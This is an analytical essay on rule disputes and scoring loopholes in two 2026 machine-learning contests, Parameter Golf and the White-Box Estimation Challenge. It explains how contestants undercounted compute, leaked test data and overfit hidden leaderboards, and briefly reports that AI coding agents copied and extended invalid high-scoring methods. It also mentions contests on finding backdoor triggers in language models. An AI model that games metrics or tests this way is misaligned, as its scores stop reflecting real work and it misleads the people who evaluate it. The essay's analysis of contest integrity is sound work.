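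Maio's own entry may also have suffered from a ruling that people understood too broadly. On 11 April, MatoTeziTanka published notes from a review of 20 entries, which appear on the page of shinegami-2002's *0.8128 BPB* (2026). The notes describe the n-gram code as clean in two of Maio's entries, including the one the ban had put at risk, but list as a problem that the n-gram stage took almost 15 minutes. If the notes are right, the entry needed a ruling on the time limit, and the ban on faulty tables was irrelevant to it.

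Contestants had little formal right to complain. OpenAI's terms for the contest said that the company would resolve any ambiguity in its "sole discretion" and would not correspond about it. They also described the leaderboard as "for entertainment purposes only". In practice, the organisers answered questions in the threads and usually gave a reason. This was much better than the terms promised, but contestants had no way to insist on an answer.

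### Four conditions

The arguments led to a clearer set of rules. Contestants worked out four conditions in a GitHub discussion thread, Issue 1017, titled "A Field Guide to Valid Submissions". As leon2k2k2k summarises them:

1. The probability of a token can depend only on the text before it, and never on the token itself.
2. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens must add up to exactly one.
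3. If a model learns from the test text, it has to score each piece before learning from it.
4. Each token is scored exactly once.

All four conditions follow from Bob's position. He can't use a token to work out its own probability, he can learn only from text he already has, and he restores each token once. The second condition is needed because if Alice gives one token a shorter code, she has to give others longer ones, and probabilities that add up to more than one would require shorter codes than this trade-off allows.

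The conditions were useful because they described faults rather than techniques, which let contestants keep what was good about n-grams. One n-gram method checked whether the correct next token started a new word before deciding whether to offer a hint, a violation of the first condition that is easy to miss. A later version removed the two parts that did this and kept a third that used only earlier tokens. The best valid entry included that third part, which a permanent ban on everything called an n-gram would have excluded.

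The conditions also gave reviewers something specific to check. In the review of shinegami-2002's entry, MatoTeziTanka quoted the first condition and listed the lines of code where the correct token entered the calculation. The review also emphasized that the table had found a match for 99.994% of tokens. The lines of code are sufficient evidence without this figure, which is weaker than it sounds because the program could fall back on matching a single preceding token, and most tokens recur many times in millions of words of text.

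### Probabilities that add up to two

Some of the most impressive claimed results used PPM-D, an old compression method that predicts text one byte at a time. To combine it with a language model, contestants had to convert the model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. For a token of *n* bytes with probability *p*, they gave each byte the probability *p*^(1/*n*). The product of these byte probabilities is *p*, so the conversion looks harmless.

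Suppose the next token must be "at", "be", "in" or "to", each with a probability of 1/4. The true loss is then 2 bits. No method can do better on average, because nothing in the earlier text favours any of the four.

The contestants' formula gives each byte a probability of √(1/4) = 0.5. Each of the two bytes then counts as 1 bit, so the total is still 2 bits. But the four possible first bytes, "a", "b", "i" and "t", each have a probability of 0.5, which adds up to 2.

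The program could also use a second predictor that stores these four words. After "t", this predictor assigns "o" a probability of 1. If the program uses only the language model for the first byte, then gives the second predictor 90% of the weight for the second byte, "o" gets a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and takes about 0.07 bits. The first byte still takes 1 bit, so the reported total is about 1.07 bits, a little over half of the true number of bits.

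The correct probability of a first byte is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens that start with it. In this example, "t" gets a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode. The "o" then follows with certainty and takes no bits, so the second predictor can't improve on the language model. According to leon2k2k2k, roughly the same thing happened in the contest, where PPM-D gave no gain over the language model alone when the calculation was done correctly.

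Someone had to check the calculation to find this fault. Testing on fresh data would not have exposed it, because the mistake was in the arithmetic and the same program would have reported a similarly low score on any new set of web pages.

### Tuning on the text being scored

In early April another technique, SLOT (Scored-position Learned Output Tuning), took over the top of the unofficial rankings. It left the trained model unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers to its output. For each short stretch of text, the program adjusted these numbers until the model predicted the stretch well, then scored the model on that same stretch.

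Maio used it with the same model design that had scored 1.1229 in March. The score fell to 0.8637 with 24 rounds of adjustment and to 0.7406 with 48, and one run with 64 reached 0.6633. The AI models Maio had consulted all predicted that the gains would level off, but they didn't. The program could adjust 1,536 numbers to fit each 96-token stretch, or 16 per token. Maio didn't know at what point this became memorising the test, and decided not to submit the 64-round version.

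This tuning is clearly a loophole, because Bob can't tune the numbers to text he hasn't restored yet. Alice could send him the tuned numbers, but she would have to count the bits it takes to send them, and the entries didn't count them. Even one round of this tuning breaks the third condition, so 24 rounds were no more legitimate than 64.

Maio also reports a practical test in which a contestant changed a single correct token and found that the model's predictions at other positions changed too. If the predictions had depended only on earlier text, changing a token could not have affected predictions before it. Anyone with the code can run this kind of check without judging a contestant's intent.

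Somebody then proposed a version that tuned the numbers only on text the program had already scored, and opened Issue 1336 to ask whether it was allowed. It should be, for the same reason that samacqua's test-time training was. MatoTeziTanka's notes of 11 April show four entries that used the ordinary version still on hold pending a decision in that thread. Other contestants had been building on the method in the meantime. One of them had copied Maio's entry, compressed the model more carefully and reached 0.7271. The lowest score that Paudel and Sheshappanavar list as verified is 1.058, so none of these figures seems to have entered the official record.

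### The test documents in the training data

The last big dispute was about data. On 30 April, after contestants had competed for weeks over thousandths of a bit, a clean entry reached 1.0576. Others soon claimed 1.047 and 1.043.

Many contestants prepared their data with the same shared script. The test set consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, but by default the script reserved only the first 10,000 documents, so training started at document 10,000. As a result, 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents, or 80%, were in the training data.

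After the discovery, leon2k2k2k audited 34 related entries and published the results on 1 May. A summary on the page of H1cSuNtDr4C0n3S's *Record* (2026), one of the clean entries, lists 25 entries with the leak, eight without it, and one that reused another entry's trained model. Every copy of the script contestants submitted was identical, with the default unchanged. The organisers disqualified the leaking entries, and a last-minute entry won with a score of 1.0565, which was 0.0011 ahead of the clean entry from earlier that day.

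None of the four conditions covers this, because they govern scoring and the fault happened during training. A model that has memorised most of the test set can still predict each token from the preceding text, give proper probabilities and score everything once. Fresh data would have helped a great deal here, because memorising old documents gives a model no advantage on new ones. Both halves of the test are therefore necessary, since fresh data would have revealed the leak but not SLOT, and checking the calculation would have revealed only SLOT.

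The case also shows why intent is a poor guide to whether a method is legitimate. Most of the affected contestants had copied the script without knowing about the fault, so it would be unfair to call them cheats, but their scores were just as wrong as if they had exploited it on purpose.

### What openness caught and what it spread

Parameter Golf is good evidence that a crowd finds errors. AnirudhRahul's rerun corrected a claim within a day. A volunteer did the audit of 34 entries, a large job, without pay. OpenAI says it sometimes received hundreds of entries a day, too many for its staff to inspect by hand, so they built an AI tool to flag suspicious ones for human review. Contestants also built tools to help less experienced people check entries against the rules. A small staff working privately would probably not have found as much.

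Public explanations were useful even in routine cases. *Record : CaseOps Gated XSA NgramTilt LQER* (vaibhavmishra1, 2026) claimed 1.0593 at the end of the contest, but the organiser cocohearts explained that one of the three required runs had used different settings. Anyone reading the thread could see that the problem was an ordinary failure to meet the requirements rather than a loophole, and could see exactly what a valid entry would need.

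But openness also spread bad methods. Someone combined himanshudongre's two-pass scoring with another entry's code the day the method appeared, before the organisers had ruled on it. The same day, another contestant wrote notes that described aamodbhatt's two-pass entry as "likely legal" and prioritised n-grams over improving the model's design. In an April review, MatoTeziTanka found the same faulty line of n-gram code in ten entries, besides one the organisers had already rejected.

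Rulings didn't always stop the copying. After the organiser explained on RoyiRa's page why the method was invalid, somebody else copied part of it on 28 March and described it as "proven +0.1 BPB, legal". That change lists an AI model as co-author. OpenAI says that the vast majority of contestants mentioned using AI coding agents, and that when an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept building on it. Other contestants did follow the rulings. One wrote in project notes on 29 March that the organisers had closed all the entries the project had been following, and that it would now build on accepted ones.

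The damage came from contestants copying publicly visible code and high scores, which they could have done even if nobody had discussed the rules. The discussions mostly worked against the copying, although a confident comment that something was probably legal could encourage it. The problem was that claims appeared immediately and rulings came later. Maio says that at the end of March the official leaderboard hadn't changed since the 19th, so contestants had to rely on unchecked claims to follow the contest. Organisers could reduce this problem without hiding anything by marking such scores as unverified or disputed.

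The shared script is the best example. The leak spread because the code was public, but that wasn't enough to expose the fault. According to leon2k2k2k's audit, the leak first appeared on 19 April. On 27 April, one contestant avoided it by downloading a correctly divided dataset, but another rebuilt the data with the old script the same day and brought the leak back. At least two of the leaking entries even mentioned the overlap in their own files, but nobody had yet opened a thread to tell everyone about it. If somebody had done so on 27 April, contestants would have had three days to retrain their models instead of a few hours.

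Invalid scores can also mislead people after a contest ends. Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed 1,430 entries and found that adding n-gram predictions was the only technique with a clearly positive effect among the strongest entries. A small effect is plausible, since the winning entry contained an n-gram component. But OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores Paudel and Sheshappanavar collected, and most of the rest came from files contestants had filled in themselves. The researchers tried to remove leaks by excluding 48 entries with scores below 0.9. That cut-off would keep a faulty entry with a less extreme score, such as Maio's first attempt with SLOT, which claimed 0.9462. The threads often contain the information needed to exclude such entries, but a researcher who collects only the scores won't see it.

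## Changing the rules while a contest is running

Maio called Parameter Golf's ban on n-gram caches retroactive because it cancelled work that had seemed legal that morning. Most contests face a similar problem. Changing a bad rule may penalise people who read it carefully and built on it, but if organisers leave it in place, the scores will keep measuring the wrong thing.

How unfair a fix to the rules is depends partly on the kind of change. A clarification tells contestants what a rule already meant. Organisers can apply one immediately to every entry if a careful reader would have reached the same answer without it. They have a motive to call other changes clarifications too, because nobody can complain of losing something the rules never gave. The SaTML organisers titled their December announcement about filters "Rules clarification", but a team that had built one of the banned defences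 while the rules were unclear still had to replace it.

A prospective change applies only to entries that arrive after it. Earlier entries keep their scores, but the leaderboard then compares scores produced under different rules. If a race timer takes two seconds off the first 20 runners' times, and the organisers fix it without correcting those times, the 21st runner has to run two seconds faster than an earlier runner to tie with them. Prospective changes therefore work best when later entries are ranked separately, such as in a new round with its own leaderboard.

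A retroactive change re-scores entries that teams have already submitted. It keeps the ranking consistent, but it can hurt teams that did nothing wrong. It seems defensible if the old score never measured what the contest was about, the new rule applies to everybody, and the teams that lose by it still have time to submit something better. Teams often don't have that time. For example, submissions had already closed when the SaTML organisers corrected their answer about capitals.

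The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a smaller contest, shows how organisers can soften a change. It was a NeurIPS contest on finding hidden triggers in language models and provoking bad behaviour from them. One of its phrases was impossible to judge properly, and the organisers replaced it after several days of feedback. Teams that had worked on the old phrase lost some effort, but they had no reliable scores for it.

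At the second Generative Red Team event, at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, people reported flaws in a language model for cash rewards. The organisers changed the reward tiers after the first day. They also rejudged the earlier reports so that nobody did worse by reporting early, and they had a body to hear appeals. Changing the rules is harder when the prize is money, because a person who has earned a reward under the published tiers has a good claim to it even if the tiers were a mistake. The safest policy is probably to pay the higher of the old and new amounts.

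### A meter that sets the score

The White-Box Estimation Challenge changed its rules much more often, and mostly in public. Each team wrote a program that received the weights of a small neural network. In Phase 1 the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, with random weights. The program had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over a very large number of random inputs. Its score was the mean squared error of its estimates, multiplied by the fraction of a computing budget it had used. Fractions below 0.1 counted as 0.1, and lower scores were better.

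The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. Each of the 32 layers needs 256 × 256 multiplications and about as many additions, so one run takes about 4.2 million arithmetic operations. The budget of 272 billion operations per network allows about 65,000 runs. The contestant qi_zhang5 put the variance of a single run at about 0.0405, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another contestant's survey of the contest's public write-ups. Dividing 0.0405 by 65,000 gives an expected error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The organisers' sampler scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

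A team that uses this method can't improve its score by changing the number of runs. Half as many runs double the error and halve the multiplier. amalgonim, in *Where the closure family’s floor actually is*, writes this as a formula, in which *V* is the variance of one run, *c* is what the meter charges for it, *n* is the number of runs and *B* is the budget:

score = (*V* ÷ *n*) × (*c* × *n* ÷ *B*) = *V* × *c* ÷ *B*

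The number of runs cancels out of the score as long as the multiplier stays above its floor of 0.1, but the charge per run doesn't. A team that halves the charge halves its score. It can do this by improving its algorithm or by finding an operation that the meter undercharges, and the leaderboard shows the same score either way.

The meter was a software library called flopscope, which replaced NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, and added a set amount to the compute count for each operation. One contestant found 472 values for operations and 18 for number formats in its tables. If any value was too low, contestants who noticed could do more computation than the meter counted. Like the packed multiplications, this would work just as well in a private re-evaluation.

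Programs could also do calculations outside flopscope. In Phase 1 the organisers timed this work and counted each second as 100 billion operations, roughly what they thought one processor core could do. This created a second way for operations to be undercounted, since some code could do more than 100 billion in a second.

The Alignment Research Center warned in its contest announcement that the counter was "definitely hackable", for example by altering the counts held in memory, and made contestants responsible for not doing so. The warning covers obvious tampering but gives less help to a contestant who uses an ordinary operation and suspects that its published count is wrong.

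### Rules meant to settle in stages

The contest opened on 28 May 2026 with a warm-up round, in which the organisers felt free to make large changes. Phase 1, which began on 18 June, was for smaller changes. Phase 2 was supposed to have fixed rules, so that entrants would know how the organisers would grade them. The original plan that AIcrowd published allowed only "operational fixes" after Phase 2 began, and only if they applied equally to all entries.

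This design is sensible because it puts most of the disruption in the warm-up, whose scores didn't carry forward. An early version of the challenge page gave a budget of 34 billion operations and a lowest multiplier of 0.5, but by the start of Phase 1, AIcrowd was describing the warm-up budget as 68 billion, and the lowest multiplier for Phase 1 was 0.1. A team that had tuned its program to the earlier figures lost some work but no prize money. Contestants in the forum thread *Feedback & Suggestions* (2026) also found that the system was grading their programs on only 5 of 100 networks and reporting the rest as failures.

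According to AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, the organisers also promised for Phase 1 that they would re-score every entry already received if feedback led to major changes in the meter. Without such a promise, a team might wait to submit until the meter stopped changing, and the organisers would have fewer entries to help them find faults.

The cash prizes for useful feedback also gave contestants a reason to report exploits. These prizes ranged from $500 to $5,000, much less than the $25,000 first prize for the best score in Phase 1, but an exploit could win first prize only if nobody else reported it. Suppose a contestant thinks an exploit has a 10% chance of staying undiscovered and would then certainly win. Keeping quiet is worth $2,500 on average, which is within the range of the feedback prizes. Reporting becomes more attractive as more people look for faults,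 because the exploit is less likely to stay undiscovered.

### The price of a multiplication

When Phase 1 began, AIcrowd announced the principle that computing with values would count toward a team's compute use but moving data around would not. In the thread under that announcement, the contestant jamespayor soon described a loophole. A complex number has two parts, so multiplying it by an ordinary number produces two products, but flopscope counted only one. A team could pack two unrelated values into a complex number and halve the count for such multiplications. jamespayor suggested doubling the count for them.

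AIcrowd replied that it already knew about this and would re-score the affected entries after the next release. Another contestant then admitted that their two latest entries were "just flops accounting tricks", with a true score of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and offered to post details of further tricks.

The delay bothered others more than the tricks did. RomanChernenko complained that nobody could tell real scores from packed numbers. In the thread where williawa had reported the undercount of batched work, one contestant likewise couldn't tell whether a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ was too poor for the top 20 or the best honest score in the contest. williawa had also asked whether it was possible to withdraw the top entry, which used the fault. AIcrowd said it wasn't, and that the entry would stay until the corrected meter re-scored it.

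AIcrowd first hoped to correct the complex-number prices within the week, then planned a release for 21 July, and moved its graders to the new prices on 24 July. Multiplying two complex numbers now cost six operations, which matches the arithmetic:

(*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

This takes four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition. Operations on 64-bit numbers now counted twice as much as operations on 32-bit numbers. AIcrowd also dropped the principle it had announced in June. Copying a value now counted as one operation and looking one up in a table counted as four, because teams had been calculating large tables in advance and reading answers from them without adding to their operation count.

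The new counting rules also penalized contestants who had exploited nothing. NumPy uses 64-bit numbers by default, so a contestant who had never thought about number formats saw their program's measured compute roughly double. jamespayor had liked the old rule, which counted all number formats equally, because people could "just use float64". The grader replaced a program's estimates with zeros on any network where it went over budget. An honest program that had used 60% of the budget, all of it on 64-bit arithmetic, would now use 120% and have its estimates replaced with zeros.

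Even so, this retroactive change seems justified. The old metering rules let teams gain extra runs, which was unrelated to finding a better way to estimate. Honest teams could often repair their programs simply by switching to 32-bit numbers. AIcrowd also moved the Phase 1 deadline from 31 July to 10 August, which gave them 17 days from the rule change. The slow response did more harm than the change. For the first five weeks of Phase 1, the leaderboard partly ranked teams by how many faults in the meter they had found.

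### Work outside the meter

The next dispute was about the timed work outside flopscope. AIcrowd counted this time as if the code used one core, but its machines gave contestants' code access to 16 virtual processors, or eight physical cores. Some teams bundled their own compiled numerical libraries and ran ordinary sampling across all the cores. The rules expressly allowed teams to bundle such code, but the organizers had not foreseen that it could use eight cores while only one was counted.

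AIcrowd now limited contestants' code to one physical core but did not change the conversion rate. It also said that most of the entries it sampled had not used the loophole. In the comments on the announcement, the contestant thylinao argued that the repair was incomplete. A single modern core can do 150 to 200 billion of the operations this contest needs per second, so work done outside flopscope still counted for only half to two-thirds as much as the same work done inside it. In the public records, thylinao had found entries that did almost all their computing outside flopscope, which had recorded only about one hundred-thousandth of the total that AIcrowd counted.

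thylinao suggested raising the conversion rate, capping the share of work that could happen outside flopscope, or publishing each entry's share so that other contestants could spot abuse. AIcrowd reserved the right to adjust the rate for the final evaluation. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left teams that made honest use of outside code unsure what their programs would cost.

In the same announcement, AIcrowd set out a general policy for exploits discovered during the final evaluation. An exploit would not by itself lead to disqualification. AIcrowd would correct the price, apply it to every affected entry, rerun those entries and explain its decisions to all participants. This is a good way to handle faults in a meter, because a team loses the artificial gain but stays in the contest, and the organisers don't have to guess whether the team meant to cheat.

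AIcrowd's answer about bit-packing fitted this policy less well. Flopscope counted one operation for each comparison of two true-or-false values. thylinao showed that a program could pack 32 such values into one 32-bit number and compare them all in a single counted operation. For 8,192 pairs of values, this reduced the count from 8,192 operations to 256. Packing 64 values into a 64-bit number didn't reduce it further, because each 64-bit operation counted double. The documentation had described gains of this type as small, and thylinao asked AIcrowd only to state their true size, not to forbid them.

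AIcrowd reproduced the result and did not change how the meter counted the operation. The meter registers packed and ordinary numbers identically, so the only remedy would have been to multiply the count for every such operation by 32, including those that did not use bit-packing. AIcrowd called bit-packing "a legitimate optimization".

sweaty_dog then asked the obvious question, whether a team could use it and still win a prize. AIcrowd said that bit-packing alone would not affect eligibility. But the Alignment Research Center would examine the leading entries by hand and might disqualify one that used the technique mainly to get a larger sampling budget than the rules intended. A contestant who had read both answers knew that the method was legal and that it might cost them the prize, depending on what a reviewer made of the whole program. This was more candid than a plain yes. It probably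 mattered little in practice, since the task consists mostly of arithmetic on decimals and not of true-or-false comparisons, but the answer put intent back into a system that had worked better without it.

### Smaller changes that nobody debated for long

The rules can also change less visibly, when organisers publish a limit but don't enforce it. This puts the teams that obey the limit at a disadvantage. The contest software gave limits of 30 seconds for a prediction and 60 seconds for a network. thylinao's team treated these limits as binding and rejected several approaches as too slow. thylinao then found a ranked entry that had taken 64.8 seconds on one network without any penalty. AIcrowd replied to thylinao in the thread about bit-packing and how 16-bit numbers are counted, but didn't address the time limits. It later still listed the Phase 1 limit as 60 seconds.

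The original plan also had each team choose one entry for the final private run. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) let teams choose two, and let them nominate an entry that had failed grading if they thought the automatic filters had wrongly rejected it. A contestant objected that the rules referred to a single submission about a dozen times and seemed to have no clause allowing the change.

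The objection was correct about the text of the rules, but it is hard to see what harm the change did. Every team got the same option to choose a second entry before the selection deadline. A second entry helps most if a team has two quite different methods and doesn't know which will do better on new networks, so the change favoured teams with more ideas or more time. The right to nominate failed entries was an improvement because it gave people a way to challenge an automatic decision.

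### Two entries disappear

Phase 1 closed to new entries on 10 August. The following week, the organisers recalculated the public leaderboard a final time, and the two leading entries disappeared. Their scores had been 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, the better of which was nearly 7,000 times as good as plain sampling. One of the two authors reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. jamesrahenry compared the old and new leaderboards and found that one other entry's score had changed by about 3%, and the remaining 147 entries on both boards had changed by less than 2%.

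This looks like a decision about two entries. It was not a general change of prices, which would have moved many scores. jamesrahenry says the leading scores were "removed, not explained". In its later announcement of Phase 2, AIcrowd reports on the progress of the Phase 1 evaluation but doesn't mention those scores.

Contestants had spent a lot of effort on these scores. trim_qewas took a running estimator and replaced its internal approximations with the true values, to see how well any method of that type could do. Even with perfect values for the main statistical properties of each layer, the score was more than five times worse than first place. The leading entry also seemed to skip calculating most of the network's layers.

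In *predicting a network without running*, a blog post written after the removal, jamesrahenry compares this work to an immune system. The post says that contestants had already concluded the scores couldn't be genuine, and that the organisers "eventually agreed". This makes the earlier analyses sound more certain than they were. trim_qewas, for example, had been trying to work out what technique the leader was using, and suggested looking at methods based on the angles between inputs. The organisers gave no reason for the removal, so nobody outside the organising team knows whether they agreed with any of these analyses.

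There may well have been a good reason for the decision and for not explaining it in detail. The rules had always forbidden teams to read the private seeds (the numbers used to generate the test networks) or alter the meter, and a detailed explanation could have shown others how to do it. But the organisers could have named the rule without describing the method. AIcrowd had promised to explain to everyone its decisions about exploits in the final evaluation, and this was the most consequential decision of the phase. Because the organisers gave no reason, outsiders can't tell whether they disqualified the entries, found a bug or let the authors withdraw.

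Outsiders learn just as little when an entry survives a recalculation. The contestant mliston found that flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions in one unusual operation, a fault that roughly doubled the number of runs a team could make. mliston reported it, declared their own best score of 8.62 × 10⁻⁸ invalid and left that entry out of their final selection, but the score seems to have stayed on the public board. The new leader, ednacob, had a score of 1.845 × 10⁻⁸ and an error about five times lower than that of the best published family of methods. jamesrahenry takes this as evidence that a better legitimate method exists. It might be, but ednacob had not published the method, and an entry can pass a recalculation because nobody has found the loophole it uses.

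### Networks that contestants had not seen

AIcrowd's main protection against misleading public scores was to also test entries on networks that didn't count toward those scores. Team Puffi, one of the highest-ranked teams to publish its methods, reported that the grader ran each entry on 100 networks but used only 50 for the public score. AIcrowd had confirmed this in its answer to marius_binner, and said it used the other 50 to watch for entries that did much worse on them than on the public networks.

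AIcrowd had said that only a third set of networks would decide the prizes, not these hidden 50. It would generate the third set from new private seeds and choose its size after seeing how close the leading entries were. jamesrahenry's blog post suggests instead that the hidden 50 already contained the real result of Phase 1. The difference matters because contestants could learn something about the hidden 50 during the phase from public records, which included the time and computing each entry used on them, though not the errors.

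The public 50 could also mislead teams that weren't trying to fit them. According to jamesrahenry, one participant calculated that the set was unusually easy, and that random generation would produce one like it about once in 500 tries. Repeated tuning to visible scores makes this worse, as the next section explains.

Several contestants designed their programs with the private test in mind. nitiz_khanal called the approach "private-safe". That contestant's program stored no answers and did not try to recognise particular networks. Before drawing its main sample, it selected which neurons to ignore and kept the uncertain ones. It also set a sample size that would stay within the budget even if no neurons could be ignored.

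pranay212 accepted a slightly worse public result for the same reason. The full version of the method used 65,536 pairs of inputs and was more accurate, but came close to the limits on difficult networks. pranay212 cut it to 56,000, reasoning that one failed network would cost more than a small average gain was worth. kaileh57 tested several settings for discarding neurons on 24 new networks and found that some settings which had looked better during development were actually worse. None of these precautions would have helped much if the public leaderboard had decided the prizes.

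### What Phase 2 changed

Prospective rule changes do least harm at a clean break such as the start of Phase 2, and the organisers made large ones then. They banned all computing outside flopscope. They also cut the conversion rate to zero and allowed a program at most 0.4 seconds per network for activities such as choosing the next operation. They lowered the limit on entries from 50 a day to 10. Teams had to accept the new rules before submitting anything.

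This settled the dispute over outside work more firmly than any of thylinao's suggestions, but teams whose Phase 1 programs depended on their own compiled code had to rewrite those programs. The time limit also had a side effect that amalgonim had pointed out in advance. Each call to flopscope uses a little unmetered time, however much arithmetic it does. On amalgonim's machine, splitting the same work into 512 small multiplications instead of 32 large ones added about 0.3 seconds, although the meter counted the same amount for both. The delay was smaller on the official graders, but a cap in seconds still partly limits how many steps a program may take.

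The organisers also changed the networks, from 32 layers of 256 neurons to 16 layers of 1,024. They said that sampling had done best in Phase 1 and that they wanted methods that work more directly from the weights to be competitive. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* express the same preference. Changing the task to disadvantage the leading methods would have been unfair in the middle of a phase, but between phases with separate prizes it is an ordinary choice about what to measure.

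In Phase 2, AIcrowd also moved part of the discussion out of public view. In Phase 1 it had asked contestants to post complaints about prices on the forum. Now it asked them to email reports of undercharging, questions about the rules and requests for exceptions to the time limit. Reporting undercharging privately keeps rivals from learning of a fault and exploiting it before AIcrowd repairs it, which was a problem in July. Granting exceptions privately is harder to defend, for the reasons that made the SaTML organisers apologise.

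The meter also changed. By late in the phase, contestants had reported a series of billing problems on GitHub, and one asked whether the final test would use the current version or a corrected one. AIcrowd answered on the forum that it would release a new version and re-score the affected entries before letting teams choose which ones to put forward. This fits the words "operational fixes" if the prices were plainly wrong, and the order was fair because teams could see their corrected scores before choosing. But a team that had planned around the published prices was in much the same position as in Phase 1, with less time left. The contest probably could not have kept its promises both to freeze the rules and to measure computing correctly while people were still finding faults.

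Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October, four weeks later than planned, and contestants expected the winners on 15 November. AIcrowd had said it would finish the private test for Phase 1 before opening Phase 2, but the opening announcement described that test as still in progress. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether AIcrowd has released the private results of either phase. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how well the repaired meter and the new networks worked, or how many of the leading public scores would have held up in the private test.

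### What the write-ups gave and what they cost

Besides complaining about prices on the forum, contestants published dozens of write-ups there around the end of Phase 1, partly because a separate $10,000 prize rewarded the best algorithmic idea. Some write-ups built directly on others. For example, pranay212 combined one team's way of skipping neurons that never fire with a carefully spaced set of inputs of a type that others had described. The combination reached an error of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with the previous best published figure of 2.18 × 10⁻⁷.

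Four teams built the same set of 66,048 input directions, known as a Kerdock design. It consists of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, plus their opposites, and covers the sphere very evenly. kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised version of the networks, no fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could reduce the error measure by more than about 0.023%. This saves later contestants from searching for a better set of that type and leaves only methods that adapt to each network or give some inputs negative weight.

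Publication also exposed disagreements. ely2sh found that one common version of the design lacked one of the 129 groups, and measured the benefit of adding it at less than 1%. Team Puffi had put the benefit at 19%. The teams used different test networks and corrections, but jamesrahenry points out that the two figures can't both describe the same thing, and that the teams have the material needed to resolve the discrepancy. If each team had sent its paper privately to the judges, probably nobody would have noticed it.

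The audits of the meter were useful even when they found no faults. qi_zhang5 checked the common operations after the July repairs and found no remaining discount. The fault mliston found was in an operation outside the range of that audit, so the two results are compatible, and AIcrowd could tell from them where to look next. AIcrowd credited four contestants by name for reports or corrections in its July and August releases. One of them, jtel, had both reported and repaired a fault that could make a charge negative.

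Contestants couldn't fix one remaining weakness. kaileh57 noted that AIcrowd didn't publish a digital fingerprint of the code it graded. A team can release its program and say that it earned the score, but outsiders can't confirm that it is the code AIcrowd graded.

The drawbacks of disclosure depended heavily on timing. williawa's report appeared while the fault could still be exploited. mliston's write-up came after the deadline, when such a disclosure could no longer change anyone's Phase 1 score. The method write-ups mostly came late too, and the contestants who published them gave up an advantage in Phase 2 in return for credit and a chance at the smaller prize.

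Many strong teams chose not to explain their methods. One write-up reports that 864 of 1,405 graded entries scored better than its own, and that almost none of those 864 were documented. As jamesrahenry observes, the score prizes reward people for keeping their methods secret. The public record of Phase 1 therefore contains many explained methods from upper- and middle-ranked entries, along with careful accounts of failure, but at the end of the phase it had no explanation of the first-place entry.

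## How contestants overfit a hidden test set

A team can work out the answers to a hidden test set without seeing it, because every score it receives depends on those answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions and a team scores 61.2%. It changes its answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises to 61.3%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 61.1%, the old one was. After about 1,000 submissions, the team could get a perfect score without reading the questions. This is an extreme case of leaderboard overfitting, where gains on the scored test set don't carry over to new data.

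If the organisers round scores to whole percentages, changing one answer will rarely change the reported score, so this trick mostly stops working, but other tricks need only rough scores.

### Voting with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that combines many random submissions into a good one. A slightly stronger version works like this:

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers to the 1,000 questions.
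2. If a set scores below 50%, flip every answer in it, so that it would now score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the 400 sets, and submit the result.

The final submission scores about 69%. The explanation starts with a single random set, which has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 ÷ 2, or about 15.8. Its average distance from 500, in either direction, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 answers. The flipping in step 2 turns every shortfall into a gain, so the average rises to 512.6 right answers, or 51.26%.

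Now take one question. Each of the 400 sets has a 51.26% chance of answering it correctly, so about 205 sets do so on average, with a standard deviation of √400 ÷ 2 = 10. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 200 sets are right, which is half a standard deviation below the average. A normally distributed number stays above that point about 69% of the time. For *k* random submissions and *n* questions, the formula is

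expected score ≈ Φ(√(2*k* ÷ π*n*))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed number falls less than *z* standard deviations above its average. With 100 submissions the attack reaches 60%, and with 2,600 it reaches 90%.

The same vote scores 50% on new questions, where it is just a majority of random guesses. The team chose which sets to flip from their scores on the original 1,000 questions, and those scores contain no information about any others.

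Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sets instead of flipping them, which would give about 64% here. They prove that the attack still works if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions, so rounding to whole percentages doesn't prevent it.

A limit on submissions helps more, but only if it is strict. In Phase 1 of the White-Box challenge, AIcrowd accepted 50 entries a day for about 53 days. A team with that allowance could send 2,650 random submissions, enough to reach about 90% on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. This tactic would not have won the White-Box challenge itself, because its prizes depended on new networks.

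More detailed scores can reveal test labels faster. Some contests ask for probabilities and add −log₂ *p* to the score for each question, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer, as Parameter Golf did for tokens. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) shows that scores of this kind can reveal test labels. For example, a team could learn three answers from one sufficiently precise score by giving "yes" a probability of 2/3 on question 1, 4/5 on question 2, 16/17 on question 3 and 1/2 on all the rest. The rest add 1 bit each either way. On the first three questions, a "no" adds 1, 2 and 4 bits more than a "yes". If the total is 5 bits above its minimum, the answers must be no, yes, no, because only 1 + 4 makes 5.

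### How far a score can be from the truth

If a team chooses all its submissions before it sees any scores, the danger is small. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound. For *k* such submissions and *n* test items, the chance that any score differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

2*k* × e^(−2ε²*n*)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2*k* ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2*n*)

With 1,000 items, ε is 4.3 points for one submission, 7.0 for 400, and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of submissions appears inside a logarithm.

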